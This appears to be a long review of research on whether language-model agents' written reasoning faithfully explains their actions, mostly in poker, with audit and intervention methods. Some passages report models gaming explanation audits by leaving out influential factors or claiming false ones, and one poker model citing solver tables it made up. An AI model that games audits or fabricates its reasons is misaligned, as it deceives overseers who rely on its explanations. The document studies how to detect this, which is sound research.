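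The table shows the results for Leduc hold'em, a miniature game with a six-card deck, one private card per player and one shared card. The last column gives the chips won or lost in 100 games against a program that plays close to equilibrium.

| Training | Heuristic reasoning | Factual alignment | Consistency | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 | −68.5 |
| Solver-based rewards alone | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.64 | −55.0 |
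| Imitation, then rewards for winning | 1.89 | 0.88 | 1.66 | −103.5 |
| Imitation, then solver-based rewards | 1.93 | 1.06 | 1.86 | −34.0 |
| ToolPoker | 1.96 | 1.95 | 1.91 | −3.0 |

Solver-based rewards alone changed none of the three scores by more than 0.04. Imitation doubled the heuristic score whichever reward followed it. When that reward was for winning, the scores for facts and consistency did not improve, and the model lost more chips than before training. That chip count is somewhat uncertain because the paper's main text attributes another of this version's losses to the model trained on solver-based rewards alone. Consistency rose only when the researchers combined imitation with solver-based rewards or gave the model a solver to consult.

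The rise in the heuristic score is hard to interpret, because the researchers used the same three measures to discard low-scoring training examples. The model learned to write in a style that the judge scores highly. The training explanations are also rationalizations, since GPT-5-mini wrote them to justify actions that the solver had already chosen.

In one published hand, the trained model held the queen of hearts, the shared card was the king of spades, and the legal actions were fold, check and raise. The model wrote that equilibrium play "prescribes calling here with probability 1.0" and cited a solver's regret tables, which it had made up, since its prompt contained no solver output. It then answered "call", which was illegal. Under the judge's instructions, this answer should get full marks for consistency.

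ToolPoker's higher consistency also has a simple explanation. Its reasoning includes the solver's recommended action, and its training rewards a final answer that matches the solver, so copying the recommendation makes the answer consistent with the reasoning. Without that reward, consistency fell from 1.91 to 1.45.

### Reading the decision from a tag

Wang's study used programs rather than a judge to compare reasoning, conclusion and action. Four copies of one model played at each table: one was told only to play well, one to reason step by step, and one to play in a cautious but aggressive style, while the fourth was given the pot-odds rule. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each played 200 hands.

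The copy that reasoned step by step had to finish with a line beginning "DECISION:" and then give its move in a format the game engine could read. Wang extracted the agent's conclusion with two programs. One searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match. The other read the decision line.

| Model | Mismatch with the move, from free text | Mismatch with the move, from the decision line |
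|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too few readable answers | 1.4% |

Players often discuss several actions before choosing one, so the last matching phrase may refer to an option the player rejected. The phrase search also found no conclusion in 49% of Haiku's answers and 24% of Gemini's. Wang concludes that most of the apparent inconsistency came from the extraction method.

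The two Gemini figures are easier to compare than the two Haiku figures. The widths of the published confidence intervals imply that both Gemini figures come from one set of about 470 decisions. Haiku's 26.4% comes from about 195 decisions and its 0.7% from about 1,900. The larger count matches a separate run with more structured instructions, so Haiku's drop may partly reflect the different instructions. The DeepSeek-Reasoner figure covers only the 62% of its answers that contained a decision line, and the rate could differ in the rest.

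The decision line also makes agreement easy, because the agent writes "DECISION: call" and then, on the next line, gives "call" as its move. A low mismatch rate shows only that the agent rarely contradicts the word it has just written. Researchers could test whether the preceding paragraphs support that word by removing the decision line and asking readers which action the remaining text favors.

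Evidence from another task suggests that a model's written reasoning and its action are strongly linked. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested whether agents would move a file, using pairs of histories that differed in whether the file was locked. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 37 pairs when it was unlocked and in 4 when it was locked. With reasoning written for the opposite history, it moved the file in 4 pairs when it was unlocked and in 39 when it was locked.

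Extraction also affects results outside poker. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared classifiers on 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced a model's answer. A phrase search classified 74.4% of the explanations as faithful. Adding language-model judges raised this to 82.6%, because they found acknowledgments that the search had missed. A pattern-matching program that treats a missing phrase as a failure will incorrectly count unusual wording as unfaithfulness.

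### Where the conclusions went wrong

To examine the step from reasoning to conclusion, Wang had Haiku play another 150 hands and write four labeled lines for each decision: its equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. Of the 1,928 readable answers, 62.1% agreed with the pot-odds reference. Wang treated the other 731 as errors and sorted the 653 that had all four lines:

- In 37.8%, the stated equity was more than 0.15 away from the simulated value. Wang calls these input errors.
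- In 33.4%, the inputs were plausible and the rule was correct, but the decision did not follow from them. These are rule misapplications.
- The remaining 28.8% were borderline cases near a threshold.

The mix depends on the model. Rule misapplications made up only 8% of the errors for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

An inaccurate equity estimate may not have caused the error. According to the published totals, Haiku's estimate was also off by more than 0.15 in nearly 30% of the decisions outside this group, so large misestimates were only somewhat more common among the errors. Some of these misestimates may also be due to the reference, since the simulation has to make assumptions about the opponents' cards.

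Wang argues that the breakdown does not depend on the reference being correct, because it compares the agent's decision with the agent's own numbers and rule. That is true of the comparison for a single decision but not of the published shares, because the reference determines which decisions count as errors and the simulated equity determines which of those are input errors. In each hypothetical decision below, the pot odds are 0.25 and the agent breaks its stated rule, which requires a raise when equity exceeds the pot odds by more than 0.05.

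| Stated equity | Simulated equity | Rule applied to stated equity | Agent's decision | Reference | How Wang's method counts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | Raise | Call | Raise | Rule misapplication |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | Raise | Call | Raise | Input error |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | Raise | Fold | Fold | Correct |

Only the decision with a simulated equity of 0.48 is counted as a misapplication. A different equity simulation could change all three classifications even if the agent's answers stayed the same. A program could avoid this by ignoring the simulation and applying the stated rule to the stated numbers in all 1,928 answers. The resulting rate of internal inconsistency would be independent of the reference.

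### A rule copied from the prompt

Wang describes Haiku as breaking its "own restated rule", but Haiku did not choose the rule. The instructions give the full text of the rule line and require the agent to answer in exactly that format. Haiku could copy the rule even if the rule did not match its own judgment, so the test partly measures whether Haiku follows instructions.

This matters because following the rule is often poor poker. When Haiku called with an equity of 0.42 instead of raising, its stated reason was that the hand was marginal against several opponents. Many players would agree. Haiku broke the rule it had copied, but its decision does follow from the reason in the last sentence of its explanation.

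Wang's test still detects a real defect. The answer contains a rule that the agent did not follow, and a reader who relied on it would predict the wrong move. Researchers would learn more about the agent's reasoning from this defect if the agent had supplied the rule. Before the game begins, they could ask it to write down how it decides between folding, calling and raising, and then check its decisions against what it wrote.

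Wang also tested whether stricter instructions would help. In another 150 hands, two seats used the original prompt and two used a stricter one. The stricter prompt told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats, and said it "MUST raise, even with a weak-looking hand" when the rule required a raise. With the stricter prompt, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%.

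The result shows that Haiku could compare the two numbers in many of the cases where it failed. Wang attributes these failures to hedging, in which Haiku follows phrases such as "a weak hand" instead of the calculation. But the same improvement would be expected if Haiku had been using its own judgment of poker and stopped when told to. Higher agreement with the reference does not mean that Haiku played better.

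### How much caution the errors show

Of Haiku's 218 misapplications, 217 (99.5%) were more passive than the rule required. Haiku usually called, checked or folded when the rule required a raise. Wang considers this the most robust finding, and argues that an agent that simply could not do the comparison would make mistakes in both directions.

However, the rule limits which mistakes are possible. When it requires a raise, every departure is more passive, because no action is more aggressive than a raise. The agent can be too aggressive only when the rule requires a fold or a call. Interpreting the 99.5% therefore requires knowing how often the rule produced each answer, which Wang does not report.

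Suppose the rule required a raise 1,000 times and Haiku did something else in 217 of those cases (21.7%). If the rule also required a fold 400 times and Haiku departed from it once (0.25%), Haiku would clearly be biased toward caution. If the rule required a fold only five times, one departure would be a rate of 20%, and there would be almost no sign of bias. The headline figure would be 99.5% (217 of 218 departures) in both cases.

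When there is no bet to match, the rule requires a raise with any equity above 0.05, so it certainly requires raises often. It should also require many folds before the flop. In Wang's sample prompt, the player must pay 10 to win a pot of 15, so the pot odds are 0.40. An average hand against three opponents has an equity of only 0.25. Haiku's caution is therefore probably real, but we can't tell how strong it is without the missing counts.

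The size of the departures has the same problem. Haiku's stated equity exceeded the threshold for a raise by 0.19 on average, but a margin that large need not be a serious failure to follow the numbers. If nobody has bet and Haiku puts its equity at 0.24, the margin is 0.19. With four players, that hand is slightly worse than average, and checking is an ordinary decision. Separating the cases with no bet to match would show how much of the apparent caution comes from them.

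### Correct calculations followed by greedy choices

A similar problem affects a widely cited result from outside poker. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 27B a *bandit* problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among buttons with unknown average rewards. The player has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others. The model had to use the *upper confidence bound* method, which gives each button the score

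average reward + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the number of the current turn and *n* is how often the player has pressed that button. The second term is larger for buttons the player has rarely pressed, and infinite for untried ones. The player then presses the button with the highest score.

Schmied and colleagues ran 64 games of 50 turns. They counted the model's reasoning as correct if the button with the highest score in its calculations was also the highest by the true formula. The reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in those cases the model pressed the right button only 21% of the time. In 58% of them, it made the greedy choice, meaning the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper's introduction instead gives 64% for greedy choices, and an appendix gives 89% for correct reasoning, but greedy choices far outnumber correct ones in either version.

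In the published example, the failure occurs before the action. After 11 turns, Gemma had pressed a blue button four times and a green one seven times. It gave them scores of 1.17 and 1.47, although the formula gives about 1.59 and 1.62. It correctly gave the untried buttons a score of infinity, but then wrote that green had the highest score. It pressed green, so its action matched its conclusion even though the untried buttons had scored higher. Under Wang's division, this is a failure in the step from reasoning to conclusion, although Schmied and colleagues describe it as knowing what to do and not doing it.

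The definition of "greedy" also limits what the 58% can mean. Once the model has tried every button, the highest-scoring button it has tried is also the highest-scoring overall, so choosing it counts as correct. A greedy choice can therefore occur only while some button is untried, and it is always the same mistake of passing over a button whose score is infinite. A model that never tries the remaining buttons can repeat this mistake on nearly every turn, so the 3,200 decisions are far from independent.

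Another experiment by Schmied and colleagues suggests that the weakness is specific to exploration. When they had Gemma 2 27B try every button once at the start, it performed almost as well as the upper confidence bound method. This result is weak support for the claim that the model is generally unable to act on correct reasoning. The model also dates from 2024, and the researchers call for tests on more capable ones.

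### Knowledge that never reaches the explanation

Checks on written reasoning also miss whatever a model represents internally but does not write down. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple statistical models called *probes* to decode hidden facts about a game from a language model's internal activity. One game was Kuhn poker enlarged to three players and 20 cards. In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the language model's answers to direct questions. Sobotka and colleagues also calculated that choosing the best action given the decoded beliefs would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games.

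An agent could state a poor estimate of an opponent's cards, apply its rule correctly to that estimate and pass every consistency check, even though a probe can find better information inside the model. The probe's result does not show that the agent could have used this information, because a probe can extract a pattern that plays no part in the model's decision.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found a more direct contradiction in a grid game. In three illustrative cases, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Those answers were not part of its reasoning for the move, so a checker given only the explanation and the action could not have found the contradiction.

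## Whether the stated reasons affect the action

Researchers can test an explanation more directly by changing the fact it cites and seeing whether the action changes. Suppose the agent with the flush draw folds to the bet of 40 and writes that the price was too high. Researchers can change the size of the bet, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and ask the agent to decide again. This *intervention* gives evidence about what the action depends on that researchers cannot get by rereading the log.

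### Varying the price of a call

The pot held 80 chips before the bet, so a bet of *b* gives pot odds of *b*/(80 + 2*b*). These equal the hand's 19.6% equity when *b* is about 26. An agent that folded because its equity was below the pot odds should therefore call bets below that size and fold to larger ones. The table compares this agent with one that folded because its notes describe the opponent as never bluffing.

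| Opponent's bet | Pot odds | Agent that folds because of the price | Agent that folds because of its notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0% | Call | Fold |
| 20 | 16.7% | Call | Fold |
| 40 (the original hand) | 25.0% | Fold | Fold |
| 80 | 33.3% | Fold | Fold |

Both agents could write the same explanation for the original fold, so a judge reading only that hand could not tell them apart. They respond differently to the smaller bets. The prediction is this precise only if the agent states its equity and its rule. If it just writes "too expensive", researchers can only check whether it calls some smaller bet.

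If the agent switches from folding to calling as the bet shrinks, its action depends on the size of the bet, but it may still not be comparing equity with pot odds. It might fold to any bet above 30 chips. Researchers could test this by keeping the bet at 40 and raising the earlier pot to 400, which lowers the pot odds to 8.3%. An agent that uses pot odds should now call, while one with a 30-chip limit should still fold. The agent might also call a small bet because it makes the opponent look weak. Stating in every version of the prompt that the opponent chose the amount at random would help to rule this out.

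A pass also does not rule out causes that the agent did not mention. The agent might respond to the price and also prefer whichever action comes first in the list. To find such causes, researchers have to vary factors that the explanation omits.

If the agent folds even to a bet of 10, that is strong evidence against its explanation, although it may have had another reason to fold that was enough on its own. Each altered hand is also a new decision, and the agent may approach it differently from the original.

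None of these tests shows whether the written sentence about the price affected the action. The agent could have made the same decision from the price in the prompt without writing anything. Because the agent writes its explanation before acting, researchers can test this by changing "the price is too high" to "the price is good" and letting the agent continue. The file-moving experiment in *Computation, Not Memory* used this method, and replacing the reasoning usually changed the action.

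### Random play and interacting reasons

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose an agent folds the flush draw 60% of the time and calls 40% of the time. Repeating the same prompt after a logged fold would produce a call 40% of the time. A researcher who lowered the bet and saw one call could easily attribute a chance result to the lower bet.

Researchers can solve this by running both versions many times and comparing how often the agent folds. They need about 97 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in folding from 60% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level.

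Counting how often the action changes is less informative. If the agent folds with probability *p* before the intervention and *q* afterwards, and otherwise calls, a run of one version will disagree with a run of the other with probability

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*).

When *p* is 0.5, the change rate is always 0.5, so an intervention that made the agent fold every time would produce the same rate as one that did nothing.

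Good play is sometimes random. In one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, the first player folds a queen to a bet two times in three, and neither the cards nor the size of the bet explains why the player folded this time instead of calling. A faithful explanation would be that the player chose randomly between folding and calling.

Interacting reasons cause a different problem. Suppose the agent calls only if the bet is small and its notes describe a frequent bluffer:

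| Opponent's bet | Notes say the opponent rarely bluffs | Notes say the opponent often bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Fold (the original hand) | Fold |
| 10 | Fold | Call |

Either the bet or the notes is enough to cause the fold, so changing only one of them leaves the action at "fold". A researcher who varied one factor at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination avoids this mistake, but the number of runs grows quickly with the number of factors. Five factors with two values each make 32 versions of a hand, or more than 3,000 runs at 97 runs per version.

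### Changing beliefs about opponents

Wang and colleagues ran an intervention test on the opponent profiles in their agents' prompts. They changed a rating for aggressiveness or risk tolerance, then had the agent make a logged decision again. They calculated the new rating as

*p*′ = σ(logit(*p*) + δ),

where logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), σ is the function that reverses it, and δ is 2.5 for an increase or −2.5 for a decrease. This keeps every rating between 0 and 1. A rating of 0.5 becomes 0.92 or 0.08, a far larger change than an agent could make after a single hand. The researchers left the wording of the prompt alone and repeated each condition in 50 runs.

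On average, the agents' actions differed from the logged ones 26% of the time after a change to aggressiveness and 27% after a change to risk tolerance. *Directional consistency*, which is meant to show whether the actions changed in the direction the new belief implies, averaged 0.89 for aggressiveness and 0.88 for risk tolerance. Wang and colleagues conclude that beliefs about opponents have a causal effect on decisions.

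They also reran the aggressiveness decisions with nothing changed, and the actions differed from the log almost as often as when the belief was lowered. The table compares the two sets of reruns and shows how much each intervention changed the share of folds.

| Agent | Actions changed, belief lowered | Actions changed, nothing altered | Change in folding, belief raised | Change in folding, belief lowered |
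|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.2% | 28.4% | −5.0 points | −4.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.6% | 15.4% | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 23.2% | 22.5% | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 26.5% | 25.4% | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.3% | 28.5% | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.6% | 27.5% | −3.3 | −4.1 |

Across all six agents and both directions, the average change rate was 25.3% with the intervention and 24.6% without it. (For GPT-4.1-mini with the belief raised, one table in the paper gives 0.2% and another 22.4%. The lower figure must be wrong, because the same row reports that the share of calls rose by 3.6 points.)

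Raising and lowering a belief should have opposite effects, but both made DeepSeek-V3.2 fold about five percentage points less often. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's folding rate moved in opposite directions, by less than half a point each way. If the paper measures these shifts from the logged games, as it does the change rates, they may mostly reflect differences between the original games and the reruns. Comparing the raised and lowered versions with each other avoids this problem, and their folding rates then differ by less than two points for every agent.

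Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the change rates are similar. They reply that random variation has no expected direction, whereas the changes after an intervention match the direction of the new belief. They also note that the rates varied little across the 50 runs.

The small variation shows only that the rates are precise. The argument about direction would be convincing if unchanged reruns scored much lower on directional consistency, but the paper doesn't report that score for them. It also doesn't give a formula for the measure. If a decision that stays the same counts as consistent, chance alone would produce a high score. If a quarter of actions changed and half of those changes went the right way by chance, consistency would be about 0.87, close to the reported 0.89. The results for individual agents fit this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed its actions least and had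 the highest consistency, while Llama 4 Maverick changed its actions most and had the lowest average.

The beliefs might still affect the agent's actions. Real effects may not show up in change rates, and they can cancel out in an average if the agent folds more with weak hands and less with medium ones. With 50 runs per condition, the researchers could compare how often each agent folded, called or raised in each hand under the raised, lowered and original beliefs. For comparison, they could also score the direction of changes in the unchanged reruns, as if someone had altered the belief.

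Even if changing the ratings clearly affected agents' decisions, this would show only that agents use the ratings, not that their explanations are faithful. To test the explanations, researchers could check whether changing the rating has a larger effect on decisions whose explanations mention the opponent's aggressiveness than on decisions whose explanations do not, as it should if the explanations are informative.

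### Why testing only the reported reasons encourages omissions

Each intervention takes many runs, so researchers will usually test only some of the possible reasons. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious choice, testing only the reasons the agent mentions, can reward the agent for leaving reasons out.

They ask a model to answer a question and then rate how much each factor in the question influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. They define the true influence of a factor, Δ, as the probability that replacing it changes the answer. They estimate Δ by making three replacements and counting the share that change the answer. The *Counterfactual Brier Score* compares the ratings with these estimates. In its normalized form, it is

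1 − the average of (reported influence − estimated influence)²,

so a perfect report scores 1.

In one example, Helen and John face difficult mathematics questions in a job interview. Helen does badly, John does well and gets the job, and the question is who is good at mathematics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "John" and gave these ratings:

| Factor | Reported influence | Estimated influence |
|---|---|---|
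| Identity (here, gender) | 0 | 1 |
| Behavior | 1.0 | 0 |
| Context | 0.7 | 0 |
| Qualifications | 0 | 1 |
| Wording of the question | 0.1 | 1 |

The squared errors add up to 4.3, so the score is 1 − 4.3/5 = 0.14. The estimates depend on how the researchers make the replacements. Changing the behavior had no effect, which is surprising because the right answer depends on who did well. But if the replacements worked as intended, an auditor who tested only the factors that the model rated above zero would have missed the influence of gender.

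Noise in the estimates creates the incentive to omit factors. Suppose the price and the opponent's record each have a true influence of 0.5 on a poker decision. An honest agent reports 0.5 for both, but an estimate from three replacements can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even this exactly correct report has an expected squared error of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.083. If the auditor tests factors in proportion to their reported influence, an agent that reports 0 for both is never tested and receives no penalty.

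The table shows the expected loss when the auditor has enough money to test one factor per decision. Under the mixed rule, the auditor spends 10% of the budget testing factors at random and the rest testing them in proportion to the report. If the agent reports nothing, the auditor makes only the random tests.

| How the auditor chooses what to test | Loss for an honest report | Loss for reporting 0 for both |
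|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the report | 0.083 | 0 |
| At random | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 10% at random, the rest in proportion | 0.083 | 0.033 |

Random testing makes honesty the better choice because the agent cannot avoid a test by staying silent. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds whenever every factor has a fixed chance of being tested, and they recommend the mixed rule as a compromise. The 10% random share was enough in almost all of their cases, but by their formula this example needs more than 25%. With 30 replacements per factor instead of three, about 3% would be enough.

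The researchers probably needed fewer random tests because they ran their models with settings that minimize randomness, so many factors changed the answer either always or never. Poker agents that vary their play would need more tests. Their decisions would also sometimes change after an irrelevant replacement, so the auditor would have to subtract the rate at which decisions change when nothing is altered.

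Giving agents a bonus for each reported factor that the auditor tests does not solve the problem, because it makes them claim factors that had no influence. The bonus can outweigh the penalty for a modest exaggeration.

Zhang and colleagues first used 4,000 sets of answers from five Qwen and DeepSeek models to calculate the best strategy for an agent that cares only about its score.

| Audit rule | Reported truthfully | Left out | Exaggerated |
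|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the report | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| In proportion, with a bonus | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Independent of the report | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The 63.1% in the top row overstates how truthful the agent was. The agent reported 0 for every factor, so it was "truthful" only about those that had no influence, and it left out every factor that mattered. The same percentage appears as exaggerated factors when there is a bonus, which suggests that 63.1% of the factors had no influence. With 10% of the tests made at random, about 98% of the agent's reports were truthful.

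Real models did not reliably find this strategy. When the researchers showed them the expected reward for each possible report, they almost always switched between honesty and silence as the rules changed. But the prompt included an instruction to pick the highest number, so this result mainly shows that the models can find the largest value in a table. They adapted much less when given only a description of the audit rule. In repeated games with feedback on their scores, the models left out more factors under proportional testing, but the researchers treat this as evidence of a tendency rather than a settled strategy.

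A poker checker that tests only explicit claims has the same weakness. An agent that writes "this is not the right spot" instead of "19.6% is below the 25% I need" cannot fail the test, because it gives no numbers to check. If developers train agents on the checker's scores, the agents may learn to be vague without reasoning about the audit. Deducting points for missing claims, as one description of the *TriEx* checker suggests, discourages vagueness but may lead agents to cite pot odds that played no part in the decision. It is safer to choose some of the factors before reading the explanation and test them whether or not the agent mentions them.

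### Players whose behavior researchers can test

Interventions can also supply cases with known answers for testing a judge. Suppose the two agents that fold to the bet of 40 are scripts. One compares its equity with the pot odds, and the other folds whenever its notes describe an opponent who never bluffs. The explanation "It folded because of the pot odds" is true only of the first script. Researchers can attach it to both players' records, include enough other hands to reveal the difference, and check the judge's verdicts against the code. The scripted players in *TriEx* would have allowed such a test, but the researchers used them only to check beliefs about opponents.

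Scripted players use simple strategies, so researchers may prefer trained ones. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) trained three players for Crafter, a survival game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. They rewarded one for progress toward diamonds and another for collecting items, and penalized the third for attacking monsters. The players can take the same action in the same situation for different reasons, so an explanation that makes sense for Crafter players in general may be wrong about a particular one.

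The resulting benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, has 41 scenarios. In each, a language model explains a player's behavior. A second model reads the explanation, predicts what the player would do in altered situations, and gets credit if the prediction matches what the trained player does.

The researchers' own method, FAX, splits a draft explanation into claims, tests them by altering the situation and running the player, and removes the claims that fail.

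| How the model produced the explanation | Correct predictions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge only | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Analysis tools, no checking of claims | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Asking the model to reflect on its draft and rewrite it, without testing any claims, raised the score only to 0.18. The strongest competing method, a dashboard that displayed raw output from the tools, reached 0.20. Language models grading fluency gave nearly full marks to explanations whether or not the explanations predicted the player's behavior. They also gave high marks for informativeness and relevance, so a judge that relies on such qualities would miss most of the difference in how well explanations predict behavior.

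The predictions come from each explanation's own claims, so different explanations face different tests. An explanation that describes a few simple habits may pass more easily than one that describes a whole strategy, and neither is penalized for omitting a cause. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a fixed set of situations for every explanation, which is the same remedy as testing factors independently of the report. Knowing how they rewarded a player also does not show why it took each action, since the player trained not to attack monsters may walk away from one to get water.

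An explainer can also use general knowledge to make good predictions about a system it has never examined. In another test, Kim and colleagues used programs that classify people from medical, financial or criminal records. A language model with no access to the programs scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for FAX and 0.5 for guessing. The model could probably predict how a diabetes classifier would treat a high glucose reading, for example.

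Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues looked for this effect in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* by disguising a game. They trained players for Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must land upright between two markers, and asked three language models to explain 44 failed landings. They then removed the game's name and reversed the order of the numbers describing the craft. Explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, while those from DeepSeek-R1 became more correct. The other scores for GPT-5 and Llama 3.2, such as helpfulness and conciseness, stayed about the same or rose.

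The drop in correctness is consistent with GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 relying on memorized knowledge of Lunar Lander. But the name also helps a model interpret the numbers, so removing it may simply have made the task harder. GPT-5 graded all the explanations, including its own, and one of the researchers checked the grades. The researchers did not plant any false explanations. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues call for more radical changes to the game. Researchers could, for instance, reverse the effect of the side engines, so that an explanation based on memory would be wrong about which way the craft turned.

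### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

Programs can check a player's reasoning more thoroughly when it consists of formal steps. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to find routes through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training examples included a record of *A\* search*, a standard method that keeps a list of cells to explore and at each step explores the one that seems to lie on the shortest route. The models learned to write a similar record before giving a route.

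The checker replays this record one step at a time. It rejects the record if, for example, a step explores a wall or expands a cell that is not on the list, or if the record leads to a different route from the one the model gives. In this setting, *valid* reasoning is a correct run of A* that produces the stated route.

The researchers trained some models on the right records and others on records swapped between mazes, so the reasoning had nothing to do with the maze. They then trained both kinds further with reinforcement learning, which improved their routes. The table shows the share of mazes each model solved and, in brackets, how many of those solutions had valid reasoning.

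| Training | Mazes without loops | Mazes with randomly placed walls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records | 79.9% (97.7%) | 56.2% (81.1%) |
| Correct records, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% (98.2%) | 89.1% (43.4%) |
| Swapped records | 83.3% (0%) | 89.1% (0%) |
| Swapped records, then reinforcement learning | 99.5% (0%) | 98.5% (0%) |

The models trained on swapped records never produced valid reasoning, but they solved more mazes than those trained on correct records. A model trained without any records solved only 10% of the mazes without loops, so writing the irrelevant steps somehow helped. Reinforcement learning almost halved the share of valid reasoning for one model but barely changed it for the other. *Position* (2025) concludes that rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily make the reasoning more valid.

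Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, ran similar tests on artificial school mathematics problems. Their program checks whether each step uses the right quantities, so it can detect a step that gets the right number from the wrong ones. In one problem, a marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A solution that used the number of manatees in place of the number of glands would still get the right total, but the program would reject it.

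The researchers trained a small model on valid solutions that needed up to 15 operations. At 15 operations, only 0.5% of its correct answers came with invalid reasoning. At 23 operations, 31.6% did, and about half of those solutions contained no arithmetic or formatting errors, so a checker that only verified the arithmetic would have passed them.

Swapped reasoning did not help in this case. Models trained on it correctly answered 81.7% of problems with up to 15 operations, compared with 87.6% for a model trained to give only the answer. On problems with 23 operations, both scored about 17%, while the model trained on valid solutions scored 58%. The benefit of irrelevant steps in the mazes therefore does not extend to every task.

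Like internal consistency, validity differs from faithfulness. Puduppully and colleagues state that they did not measure whether the reasoning reflects the model's computation. In both studies, the researchers trained small models from scratch, so large models may behave differently.

One experiment by Puduppully and colleagues shows how an intervention can overturn a plausible interpretation. The model's solutions rarely contained unnecessary steps, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that it planned which quantities to calculate. But every training question asked about the last quantity in a chain of calculations. The experiment kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. In the larger problems, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%, and nearly all of those steps belonged to the chain leading to the usual final quantity.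 With the original questions, a model that selected the steps it needed would have looked the same as one that calculated toward the end of the chain.
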